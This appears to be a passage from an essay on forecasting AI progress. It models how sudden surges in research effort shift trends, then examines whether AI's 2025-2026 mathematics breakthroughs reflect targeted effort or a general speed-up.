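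The computing power used in large AI training runs shows how widely *g* can vary. OpenAI found that this computing power doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012 and then every 3.4 months until 2017. Over the past decade, it has grown about fourfold a year on average.

| Past growth in effort | *g* | Years gained from 20 times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 22% a year | 0.2 | 15 |
| Doubling every two years | 0.35 | 8.6 |
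| Fourfold a year | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Doubling every 3.4 months | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The formula treats the whole gain as immediate, but research builds on earlier work, so the running total of effort is often a better measure than this year's budget. If a team multiplies yearly effort by *m* and keeps it growing at the old rate, its lead over the trend after *t* years is

ln(1 + *m* × (e^(*gt*) − 1)) ÷ *g* − *t*

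With 20 times the effort and *g* = 0.2, the lead is 7.5 years after one year of work, 9.9 after two and 12.8 after five. It approaches 15 years but never reaches it. With *g* = 1.5, nearly all of the two-year lead comes in the first year of work.

A sudden increase probably also achieves less than gradual growth to the same level. A field that grows twentyfold over 15 years has time to train newcomers, build tools and learn from each round of results. A team that grows twentyfold in a few months has to do all of this at once. A discount *k* between zero and one allows for this:

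years gained = *k* × (ln *m*) ÷ *g*

Setting *k* to 0.5 halves the gain, to 7.5 years in the slow-growing case and one year in the fast-growing one. This value means that 20 times the effort, added suddenly, works as well as about 4.5 times the effort added gradually. No study has established a general value for *k*, so forecasters should try several.

Only the extra waste that comes from growing suddenly is a reason to lower *k*, because the past trend already reflects ordinary diminishing returns. Suppose useful effort equals effort raised to a fixed power such as 0.6, so that doubling the number of researchers always produces less than twice as much. The team's gain then shrinks to 0.6 × ln *m*, but the past trend's growth rate was also only 0.6 × *g*, so the two factors of 0.6 cancel.

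### Progress that comes with time

So far the calculation attributes all past progress to effort on the measure itself. Economists have tested a similar assumption in manufacturing for decades. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of building an aircraft falls as a power of the number already built:

cost = constant × (cumulative production)^(−*b*)

Wright observed that cost fell by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. Wright's law has the same form as the effort formula, with cumulative production as effort and the logarithm of cost as performance. The main alternative is a generalised Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year regardless of production.

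Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, call these the two best statistical methods yet found for forecasting average global costs. Researchers have tested them on about 60 technologies, but production in those data grew roughly exponentially, which makes the two methods equivalent. Wright's law should in principle do better when the forecaster knows future production, but *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two methods' errors were highly correlated.

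The forecasts differ once growth in production changes. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that if solar and wind kept expanding at their current pace, they would supply all useful energy by around 2036, so the expansion has to slow. The median forecast for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 is about $8 per megawatt-hour using a time trend, and $12 to $15 using Wright's law with plausible slower expansion. Baumgärtner and Farmer consider this difference small compared with the forecasts' uncertainty. A steady slowdown in effort may therefore matter less than a sudden twentyfold increase on a neglected measure.

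Milk production shows how badly the effort formula can fail when effort grows slowly. In the 2017 study's data, the cost of milk fell by about 2% a year while cumulative production grew by only 0.7%. Applied to these figures, Wright's law implies that doubling cumulative production would cut the cost by more than 80%, equal to nearly a century of progress at 2% a year. More likely, most of the savings came from other sources, such as better machinery and transport, and would have happened even if less milk had been produced.

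To separate the effects of time and production, researchers need a case where production did not grow smoothly and demand did not depend on cost, because falling prices normally lead people to buy more. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found such a case in American military production during the Second World War. Orders followed the needs of the battlefield, and a War Department review board explained that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Defence spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942, and orders later levelled off and fell.

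Ford's M-20 armoured car illustrates the method. Monthly output peaked at 400 in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, but the hours of labour per car kept falling as the total number built rose. Lafond and his co-authors fitted an equation with both influences to data on hundreds of products:

cost = constant × (cumulative production)^(−*b*) × e^(−*at*)

Here *a* is the rate at which costs fall with time alone, for example through ideas borrowed from other industries.

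| Wartime data | Fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production | Share of the total fall due to time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles (152 series) | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices in seven branches of the War Department | 7% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and time contributed about equally. The estimated effect of experience on contract prices is not statistically significant, and the effect varied widely between products. Monthly output made almost no difference once they accounted for cumulative production and time. This supports measuring effort as a running total. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of forecasting methods, describes Goddard's law as using annual production instead.

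The wartime factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs, while AI researchers keep changing theirs, and the data could not separate practice on the factory floor from research. The study is therefore better evidence that both influences matter than a source of exact numbers for AI. If a share *s* of past progress came with time, the forecaster should apply the effort formula only to the rest:

years gained = *k* × (1 − *s*) × (ln *m*) ÷ *g*

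For a narrow AI measure, *s* covers improvements that arrive without anyone working on that measure, such as cheaper chips or better general-purpose models. With *s* = 0.5, a twentyfold increase at *g* = 0.2 brings forward 7.5 years of progress instead of 15. If *k* is also 0.5, it brings forward about four years.

The share *s* is usually larger where effort grows slowly. In the labour data, cumulative production grew by about 20% a month, and time accounted for a third of the fall in labour hours. If production had grown by 2% a month with *a* and *b* unchanged, time would have accounted for more than 80%. As *g* falls towards zero, 1 − *s* also falls and the gain approaches a fixed limit, so the adjustment prevents absurd results like the one for milk.

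### A rough test on Go

AlphaGo's largest version used 1,920 CPUs, about 53 times as many as the 36 or so that Brundage found behind its biggest rivals. If the computing power behind Go programs had been doubling every two years, as hardware often did, *g* was 0.347 and the plain formula gives

(ln 53.3) ÷ 0.347 = 11.5 years

This calculation is only an illustration. It leaves out AlphaGo's GPUs, its new algorithms, its training data and the size of DeepMind's team. It also assumes faster hardware produced all the earlier progress.

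The result is much too high. Okun, reporting from a 2017 Go summit in Wuzhen, writes that DeepMind measured the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui as able to give four handicap stones to the best earlier programs. At the old pace of roughly one stone a year, that is a lead of about four years, and both better algorithms and extra machines contributed to it.

Allowing for other sources of progress reduces the overestimate. Grace found that algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware in many fields, which puts *s* between a third and a half. This lowers the estimate to between 5.7 and 7.6 years, or between 2.9 and 3.8 years with *k* = 0.5. The second range is close to four years, but a guessed discount can make almost any formula fit a single case.

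Comparing two versions of AlphaGo isolates the effect of hardware better. They had the same algorithms and training, but the version that played Fan Hui used 25 times as many CPUs and 22 times as many GPUs during play as the main single-machine version. The plain formula predicts about nine years of progress from the extra hardware, but the larger version was only about one stone stronger, or one year of progress at the old pace.

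In image recognition, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance every 16 months over seven years. Hardware became about 11 times more efficient over the same period. These gains multiply, so their exponential growth rates add: roughly 0.34 a year for hardware plus 0.52 for algorithms, or 0.86 in total. A forecaster who counted only hardware would equate a twentyfold increase in computing with almost nine years of progress, but the combined rate gives about three and a half.

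### Goals without a score

The formula needs adapting for goals such as proving a theorem, where partial progress earns no score, so there is no trend line to extend. One option is to treat past effort as a series of failed attempts. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) used this approach to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost.

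His starting point was Laplace's rule of succession, a method for estimating the chance of an event from past successes and failures. Each year counts as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and every failure lowers the estimate of that chance. In the version he favours, if the first trial had a chance of 1 in *N* and *n* trials have failed, the chance of success within the next *t* trials is

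*t* ÷ (*N* + *n* + *t* − 1)

Laplace's rule starts with a 50% chance of success in the first year, so *N* is 2. After 64 years without AGI, from 1956 to 2020, it gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson thought 50% was far too high for the first year of a new field. He preferred a first-year chance of 1 in 300, which gives a 4% chance by 2036.

He then counted trials by effort instead of years, treating each 1% rise in total researcher-years as one trial, so a faster-growing field has more trials per year. Davidson assumed that AI research was growing by 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research overall, and the chance by 2036 rose to 8%. Counting growth in the computing power of the largest training runs raised it to 15%, partly because that version also gave weight to a later starting date.

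This method gives the effort formula again. Each trial is a 1% increase in total effort, so multiplying total effort by *m* produces about 100 × ln *m* trials, while an ordinary year produces about 100 × *g*. A surge therefore equals (ln *m*) ÷ *g* ordinary years of attempts. Davidson notes that a fixed exponent for diminishing returns would not change his results.

Suppose that a small field has worked on a conjecture for ten years, and that a forecaster at the start would have given about even odds of a proof within 20 years, so *N* is 20. The chance of a proof in the next five years at the usual pace is 5 ÷ 34, or 15%. If a surge adds 15 years' worth of attempts to that period, the chance rises to 20 ÷ 49, or 41%. The surge quadruples the number of attempts but less than triples the probability, because all the attempts share the same unknown chance of success, which may be low.

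The calculation's weak point is the value of *N*. A commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the framework, objects that research has no clear "first trial" that anyone could sensibly assign a probability to. Davidson acknowledges that this input is hard to estimate and affects the result more than any other. The combinations of inputs he finds plausible give a 1 to 18% probability of AGI by 2036. Forecasters of narrower goals have somewhat better evidence, such as how long people took to win comparable prizes, but it still leaves a wide range.

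Measuring trials by effort also requires a forecast of effort. Davidson's cautious scenario assumed that the largest training run in 2036 would cost $100 million and that computing would be 100 times cheaper than in 2020. Such a run would use about 2,200 times as much computing power as GPT-3's. If computing power per run grew fourfold a year, training runs would have reached that level by early 2026, ten years sooner than in his scenario.

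### Two routes to one milestone

A forecast for a neglected goal should combine the chance that existing efforts succeed with the chance that a new team starts and succeeds. Suppose the trend puts a milestone eight years away, and the forecaster gives it a 5% chance of arriving within five years. Effort on the measure grows at *g* = 0.2, and a well-resourced team would multiply it by 20. For simplicity, suppose also that no past progress came from the passage of time alone.

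By the running-total formula, the team would need about 11 months to make eight years of progress if sudden effort worked as well as gradual effort. It would need 21 months at *k* = 0.75 and a little over three years at *k* = 0.5. It would finish within two years if *k* is at least 0.7. A forecaster who thinks there is a 60% chance that *k* is that high can treat the project as a two-year attempt with a 60% chance of success. The 60% should be an estimate for a goal that a team has chosen, because teams tend to choose goals that look ready.

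To finish within five years, the team has to start within three. If a commitment could come at any moment, at a rate of 0.15 a year, the chance of one in time is

1 − e^(−0.15 × 3) = 36%

Treating 15% as the chance over each whole year would give 39% instead. Multiplying 36% by the 60% chance of success gives 22% for the fast route. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

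1 − (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.22) = 26%

The plain trend gave 5%. Most of the difference comes from the chance of a project that probably won't start in time, so the most likely outcome is still five years without the milestone.

Whether the two routes are independent makes little difference to the total. It would be 22% if the slow route could succeed only in cases where the fast one did too, and 27% if the two never succeeded together. The other inputs matter more, and the next table varies them one at a time, over ranges meant to reflect how little an outsider may know.

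| Input | Original value | Less favourable value | More favourable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment rate per year | 0.15 | 0.05 gives 13% | 0.45 gives 47% |
| Chance that the team succeeds | 60% | 30% gives 15% | 90% gives 36% |
| Time the team needs | 2 years | 4 years gives 13% | 1 year gives 31% |
| Chance on the old trend | 5% | 2% gives 23% | 10% gives 30% |

The commitment rate has the largest effect, partly because its range is wide. Extrapolating past scores, even carefully, can change the result by only a few points, so the forecaster's time is better spent finding out who might take on the goal. If a team has visibly started and has at least two years left, the forecast rises from 26% to 62%. If the forecaster somehow learns that nobody will start in the next three years, the forecast returns to 5%.

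The second route matters most for forecasts roughly two to ten years out. Within the first two years, it adds nothing unless a team is already at work or can finish unusually fast. Over ten or more years, the old trend may well reach the milestone anyway, so a new team mostly changes the date.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

A common mistake is to add a surge in effort to a trend that already includes it. Between 2012 and 2017, the largest training runs grew roughly tenfold a year, partly because laboratories kept spending more on them. A line fitted to the results from those years already reflects the increased spending, so a forecaster who raises the forecast to account for larger budgets counts that spending twice.

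The forecaster should instead compare the new team's effort with the effort the field would have reached by the time the team starts. Suppose a team will start in three years with 20 times today's effort. At *g* = 0.2, the field's effort will have grown 1.8-fold by then, so the team's effort will be 11 times the field's and the gain will be 12 years instead of 15. At *g* = 1.5, the field's effort will have grown 90-fold, so the team's effort would be below the trend.

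When a trend includes a surge in effort, *g* is also a poor guide to future effort. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) estimated how long the rapid growth in training runs could continue. He put the cost of the largest at about $10 million and estimated that costs were rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that pace, a single experiment would cost $200 billion, about 1% of American GDP, within five or six years. He concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 more years, with the low end reflecting the limits of private budgets and the high end assuming much cheaper hardware. Growth in training runs has since slowed.

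Another error is to treat separate goals as independent. Suppose that ten goals each have a 26% chance of success within five years. If they were independent, there would be about a 5% chance that none succeeds and a 2% chance that six or more do. But one laboratory might pursue several of them, or one better model might help with all of them. Suppose there is a 25% chance of such a shared advance, which would give each goal a 70% chance of success, and that without it each has only an 11% chance. The average is still about 26%, so the expected number of successes hardly changes, but the chance that none succeeds rises from 5% to 23% and the chance that six or more do rises from 2% to 21%.

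The logarithm can also mislead when a missing idea blocks progress. It implies that every doubling of effort helps, but more work on the existing method may stop helping well short of the goal. In wind power, for comparison, Baumgärtner and Farmer found that turbine costs had fallen by about 4% a year, while the remaining investment costs, such as installation and permits, had not fallen. They expect the total cost of wind electricity to level off at around $35 per megawatt-hour, however cheap turbines become. Similarly, an AI team might improve the parts it knows how to improve until the remaining part limits the score.

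A forecaster can account for this possibility by lowering the chance of success. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the goal needs an idea nobody has yet, in which case a large team would succeed only 10% of the time. If the chance of success is otherwise still 60%, the overall chance falls to 40%, and the forecast for the milestone falls from 26% to 19%. The missing idea could also arrive and make progress faster than the formula predicts. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) warns that any equation for a technology's cost is likely to fail when the technology changes substantially.

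### When to keep the plain trend

Modelling a surge in effort isn't worthwhile when it would move the forecast date by less than the trend's usual error. For a broad measure on which effort grows fourfold a year, a laboratory that doubles its effort beyond the trend gains only six months, even without any discount. Within weeks, Cotra's forecast of time horizons proved wrong by more than that, because the past rate was uncertain. More data on the recent rate would have helped her more than an estimate of one laboratory's extra spending.

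The plain trend is also adequate when the fast route has little chance of affecting the answer. With a commitment rate of 0.02 a year, the fast route in the worked example has a chance of about 3.5%. That would add a lot to a trend forecast of 1%, but little to one of 40% that could easily be wrong by ten points.

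## Telling a targeted jump from a general speed-up: mathematics in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, AI systems matched the world's best school students at mathematics. By the end of November 2026, they had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Almost nobody had forecast this, and its implications for other AI forecasts depend on the cause. If laboratories simply concentrated their resources on mathematics, forecasts about law or robotics need little change. But if the same systems improved at nearly everything, most AI forecasts from 2024 are too slow.

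### What forecasters expected

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six hard problems a year for school students. In November 2021, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach its gold-medal standard by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and subject experts debated their answers to a similar question. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of gold by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the standard in July 2025.

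One result can't show that an 8% forecast was unreasonable, but it does favour whoever gave the higher number. Someone who had trusted Christiano and Yudkowsky equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one on this question. However, two laboratories reached the milestone in the same month, which looks more like Christiano's picture, in which several teams steadily improve on a contested measure.

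Forecasts about research mathematics did much worse. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027. An OpenAI model solved a Millennium problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted such a result, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

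Todd also made a forecast for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of expert-level problems with known answers. In August 2025 he expected AI to reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of his fellow panelists. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

The size of this miss is clearer in odds than in percentages, because a score near 0 or 100 barely moves even when a system improves a lot. Todd's two figures imply that the odds of solving a FrontierMath problem would grow about 2.9-fold a year between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. In the first nine months or so of 2026, the actual odds grew 23-fold, from about 0.67:1 to about 16:1. Todd says he had not appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. He had also doubted that AI would move easily from hard problems with known answers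 to problems that needed a new idea.

### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

On May 20, 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof by an AI model. On August 1, OpenAI announced ten further advances by a model named Astra.

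The largest release came on October 6. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them. OpenAI listed 63% of those 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Results took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

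One result in the release concerned the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros still in question lie in the strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all have real part 1/2. Until October, mathematicians had excluded them only from a narrowing sliver at the edges of the strip. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which by symmetry rules out a quarter of the strip. OpenAI said that this proof did not come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it needed far more than three hours.

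Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, found a proof of the full hypothesis with Claude and produced a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the problem, said "I really did not see this coming at all", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math’s greatest riddle* (2026).

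To measure the whole wave, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 were resolved within six months, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. At the earlier pace, 32 resolutions would have taken more than 34 years, so this is a discontinuity of at least 33 years.

### A steadier trend underneath

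A count of famous problems solved shows progress only above a threshold. A system that solves one open problem in a thousand scores about the same as one that solves none, because few of its successes will be well known. A better series is the share of problems solved when a laboratory works through a long list. Quanta Magazine reports two such attempts by teams at Google DeepMind, both on Erdős problems, and OpenAI's October release provides a third.

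| Attempt | Problems tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind-led team, January 2026 | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| DeepMind team, May 2026 | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | about 4,000 | 372 | 9.3% |

The odds of success rose about 18-fold between January and October, or 11-fold if only the full solutions in October count. The odds on FrontierMath grew somewhat faster, rising 23-fold over a similar period. Extending the January and May results at a constant growth rate would have given a prediction of about 15% for October, which was a little too high.

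The three attempts are not directly comparable. The DeepMind team narrowed its May list to problems already written in formal logic, OpenAI chose its own list, and the systems came from different companies. Even so, the shares suggest fast progress that a forecaster could have seen by May, rather than a single leap in the autumn. The number of famous problems resolved did leap, because a success rate that had been too low to matter became high enough to resolve dozens.

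This doesn't settle why the success rate rose so quickly. The models may have improved at mathematics in particular or at reasoning in general, and people may have got better at using them.

### How much of it was targeting?

AI laboratories chose mathematics as a target. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting Erdős's scattered problems on a website, and by August 2025 it listed nearly 1,000. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that "labs realized that this could effectively be a benchmark". The two DeepMind teams that worked through the collection had 24 and 21 people. Jacob Tsimerman received the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, in July 2026 and announced the same day that he was leaving academia for OpenAI.

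Mathematics also suits reinforcement learning. Many of its open problems had been neglected. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz quotes an insider's joke that when AI solves a problem in your own field, it has beaten the one person who had seriously tried it in ten years.

But most of the early results on Bloom's list came from outside the laboratories. Bloom was surprised that hobbyists and undergraduates using public models had produced more of them than the companies had with their internal models. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, solved one problem with GPT-5.2 Pro by January 4, 2026. They had found that the model did better if they hid the fact that the problem was unsolved. Price would then ask a fresh copy of the chatbot to check the solution, and repeat this until the argument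 held together. None of this took a large team or budget, so the ability was already in a general product.

The ten results of August led to an argument about the same question. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000, excluding the major problems it had tried and failed to solve. Alpöge then gave the ten problems to Claude Fable, a rival company's model, which solved five within a day with a generic prompt and no internet access. Elliot Glazer, a mathematician, concluded that Astra was not a step change and that OpenAI had made a concerted effort to get results from it, some of which OpenAI's previous model could have produced. Mowshowitz thought that Astra might still be much better at finding which problems could be solved, and that outsiders couldn't yet tell.

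Five out of ten is hard to interpret because the ten problems were chosen because Astra had solved them. Suppose two equally good models can each solve 10 problems on a list of 100. The second model will solve only about one of the first model's ten if chance decides which problems each can solve, but all ten if difficulty does. The second model may also solve problems the first one missed, which a test limited to the first model's successes can't show. A fair comparison would give both models the whole list with the same prompt and budget. OpenAI published no such comparison, which Mowshowitz also criticised.

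One of the ten problems allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Henry Yuen, who proved a weaker version of a theorem about quantum games in 2016, tried GPT-5.5 on the stronger version about a month before the announcement and made little progress. Astra then proved it, and so did Claude Fable. These proofs seem to reflect better models and not only more attempts, although Yuen may have been less persistent in his single trial than OpenAI was.

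Epoch AI has since built a benchmark that allows a fairer comparison, which it describes in *AI in math*. The benchmark contains 68 significant Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, and systems have to prove or disprove each one in Lean within a fixed budget. Later models will be tested on the same problems with the same budget, so a higher score can't come from spending more on each attempt.

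### Three hours and the training behind them

The low cost per problem is the best evidence that concentrated effort isn't the whole explanation. If OpenAI spent as much on each failure as on each success, the standard procedure cost between $400,000 and $4 million for all 4,000 problems, or $100 to $1,000 each. That budget would barely pay a team of mathematicians to read the problems. No single problem received nearly as much effort as DeepMind put into Go.

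However, this cost excludes training. Like AlphaGo Zero, a model that is cheap to run may have needed a great deal of training, perhaps on millions of mathematics problems. OpenAI has not said how much of its training went into mathematics. A low cost per attempt therefore rules out a concentrated effort on each problem, but OpenAI may still have targeted mathematics as a whole.

When a laboratory can try 4,000 problems at once, the commitment rate for any problem on its list is close to 100%, so a forecaster gains little from asking whether a team will take on a particular one. Before 2026, the natural starting point for a forecast about an open problem was the number of people working on it, but now it is the success rate on similar problems.

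Most of the results came from a capable model and cheap attempts, but at least some of the most famous problems seem to have taken concentrated work. OpenAI's zeta result lay outside its cheap procedure. Anthropic's work on the Riemann hypothesis began more casually. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, a review of public records from August 2026, reports that an employee who is not a mathematician prompted Claude to "take a real stab" at it and left the mathematical choices to the model. In August this produced an improvement on a related result but no proof. The proof came three months later, after Alpöge had worked on it with internal models, and he said that a full written version would be extremely long.

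### What the survey had already assumed

The researchers surveyed in December 2024 forecast a date 28 years too late. Their overlooking concentrated effort could explain the error only if the survey question left open whether a laboratory would try to reach the milestone.

The survey belongs to the same series as the one Grace and her colleagues ran in 2023, which asked when a task would be feasible for a laboratory that chose to attempt it. Repeated surveys usually keep their wording so that the answers can be compared. If this one did, respondents were asked to assume that a laboratory would try, so a wrong guess about who would try cannot explain the forecast error.

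Effort could still have affected the answers indirectly. In 2024, most people judged AI's mathematical ability from general models, and nobody had put much effort into getting those models to solve research problems. Some respondents may also have allowed for the possibility that nobody would try, despite the question's wording. Either mistake would probably have affected forecasts of other tasks in the same survey too.

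The survey's error is therefore better evidence of a general underestimate than the Olympiad forecasts are. Christiano, Yudkowsky and the tournament's participants were forecasting whether an event would actually happen, so their probabilities had to allow for the chance that nobody would try.

### Looking outside mathematics

The most useful evidence about a general speed-up comes from measures that were not part of the surprise. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a general index, with separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6, had come out about two months earlier and scored 162 on the general index. Astra's mathematics score was four points above its general score, and its general score was four points above GPT-5.6's, so by this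 measure specialising in mathematics was worth about as much as one release.

Anthropic's models show the opposite pattern. In May, Epoch AI found that Claude models had typically done worse at mathematics than their general scores would suggest, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 in general and 167 on software. Anthropic still produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. An internal model may have had a different balance of abilities, and an index built from benchmarks with known answers may be a poor measure of research ability. But if a specialised push on mathematics were the main cause of the progress, we would not expect the most famous theorem to come from the laboratory with the weaker record in the subject.

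Other forecasts also underestimated progress. Todd expected a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, but the best score was already 53% a year before that. Most panel members expected models to reach a three-hour time horizon at 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and models reached it in April. Both are measures of programming, which laboratories target as much as mathematics, so they are evidence of a speed-up in a second field but don't show that it is general.

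The August review of public records covered fields where success is equally easy to check and found very uneven results. Reports of security flaws had risen sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by August 5, 2026, and Microsoft was disclosing flaws at about 2.5 times its 2025 rate. Mathematics had accelerated somewhat, although most of the famous results came after the review.

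Optimisation had not clearly accelerated. The chess program Stockfish was still gaining around 50 Elo points a year from better software, as it had since 2013. Gurobi, a commercial program for scheduling and planning problems, had become 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster in its last four yearly releases. A computer can measure a chess program's strength as reliably as it can check a proof, so automatic checking alone can't be enough to produce a speed-up.

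The review gives several possible reasons, starting with money. Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing software flaws, while only one change to Stockfish credited a language model. This contrast fits an explanation based on effort. Stockfish is also heavily contested and may have little room left to improve, and laboratories may be finding better algorithms for their own use without publishing them. Even so, the published record in August did not show that AI had sped up every field with a checkable answer.

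### Tasks that need judgement

A general speed-up should also appear on tasks where nobody can check the answers automatically. Kinniment and colleagues, who found that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, included some such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

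Models' judgement is still improving. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. A few tasks with two or three grades can't show whether that improvement is faster than before. To detect a speed-up in judgement, a forecaster needs a series of past scores, and few past scores exist.

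Faisal also describes a calculation by the investor Ramez Naam, who used data OpenAI and Google DeepMind published about their own employees' work. At 80% reliability, models could handle real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, and Naam found that the gap had roughly tripled since June. If that is right, progress on tidy tasks with checkable answers has sped up much more than progress on ordinary work.

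The 3.6-month doubling time is fairly solid for the tasks it covers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The time horizons were much less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. Forecasters can therefore be more confident using METR's chart to judge whether progress has sped up than to judge what a model can do today.

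### The speed-up inside a laboratory

A general speed-up also needs a cause that affects many measures at once. The obvious candidate is AI systems doing AI research, because a laboratory can apply the extra labour to any problem it chooses. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct study of this. It estimates that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate, and the public basis for that estimate is the company's own version of Epoch AI's general index.

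The published estimate is a speed-up of 1.9 times since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers are included, the estimate drops to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which could make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are.

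*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR guessed AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check the size of the speed-up better than its cause. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers.

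Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much effort such a speed-up implies. Capabilities depend on training compute and on better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments, and if the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that amount:

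2² to 3² = 4 to 9 times as much labour

Cotra thinks the true figure may be closer to ten, since easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally put their speed-up at about 12 times. The equal weighting is only a simple assumption, though the two figures roughly agree.

If the pace doubles, a trend is one year ahead of schedule after a year. The count of famous problems ran 33 years ahead, which is compatible with a doubled pace only because that count has a threshold. Forecasters should apply the general speed-up, a factor of 1.4 or 1.9, to other trends rather than the 33-year lead.

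### Which forecasts to move

Both explanations predict a jump on the targeted measure, so other measures have to decide between them. The findings fall into three cases.

| What the forecaster finds | What to update |
|---|---|
| Only the targeted measure ran ahead, or older systems catch up when given the same training, tools and budget | That trend, and the commitment rate for similar goals |
| Measures that share some feature with it, such as checkable answers, also ran ahead with little extra effort | The trends that share the feature |
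| Measures without the feature ran ahead too, or AI has added effort across a laboratory's research | All trends, by the size of the general speed-up |

Google's 2022 jump on the MATH benchmark belonged in the first row, while mathematics in 2026 belongs mainly in the second. Several companies made progress, as did hobbyists using public models, and the gains extended to programming and the search for security flaws. Optimisation lagged, however, and judgement was still weak. The areas that advanced seem to share answers that a computer can check and that somebody will pay to pursue. For a goal of that kind, a forecaster should put heavy weight on the recent fast rate, especially because jumps have often come with lasting changes in the rate of progress.

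Suppose the forecaster begins with even odds between a targeted jump and a general speed-up, and picks three measures that nobody targeted. Under a general speed-up, each has an 80% chance of running clearly ahead of its trend. Without one, the chance is 30%, since trends often err anyway. If all three are ahead, the odds of a general speed-up are

(0.8 ÷ 0.3)³ = 19 to 1

If only one measure is ahead, the odds are about 5 to 1 against. The forecaster should choose the measures before looking at the results, because after a surprise it is easy to remember only the trends that also sped up. Related measures should count for less. Three programming benchmarks on which the same laboratories compete may amount to one observation, and then the odds are only 2.7 to 1.

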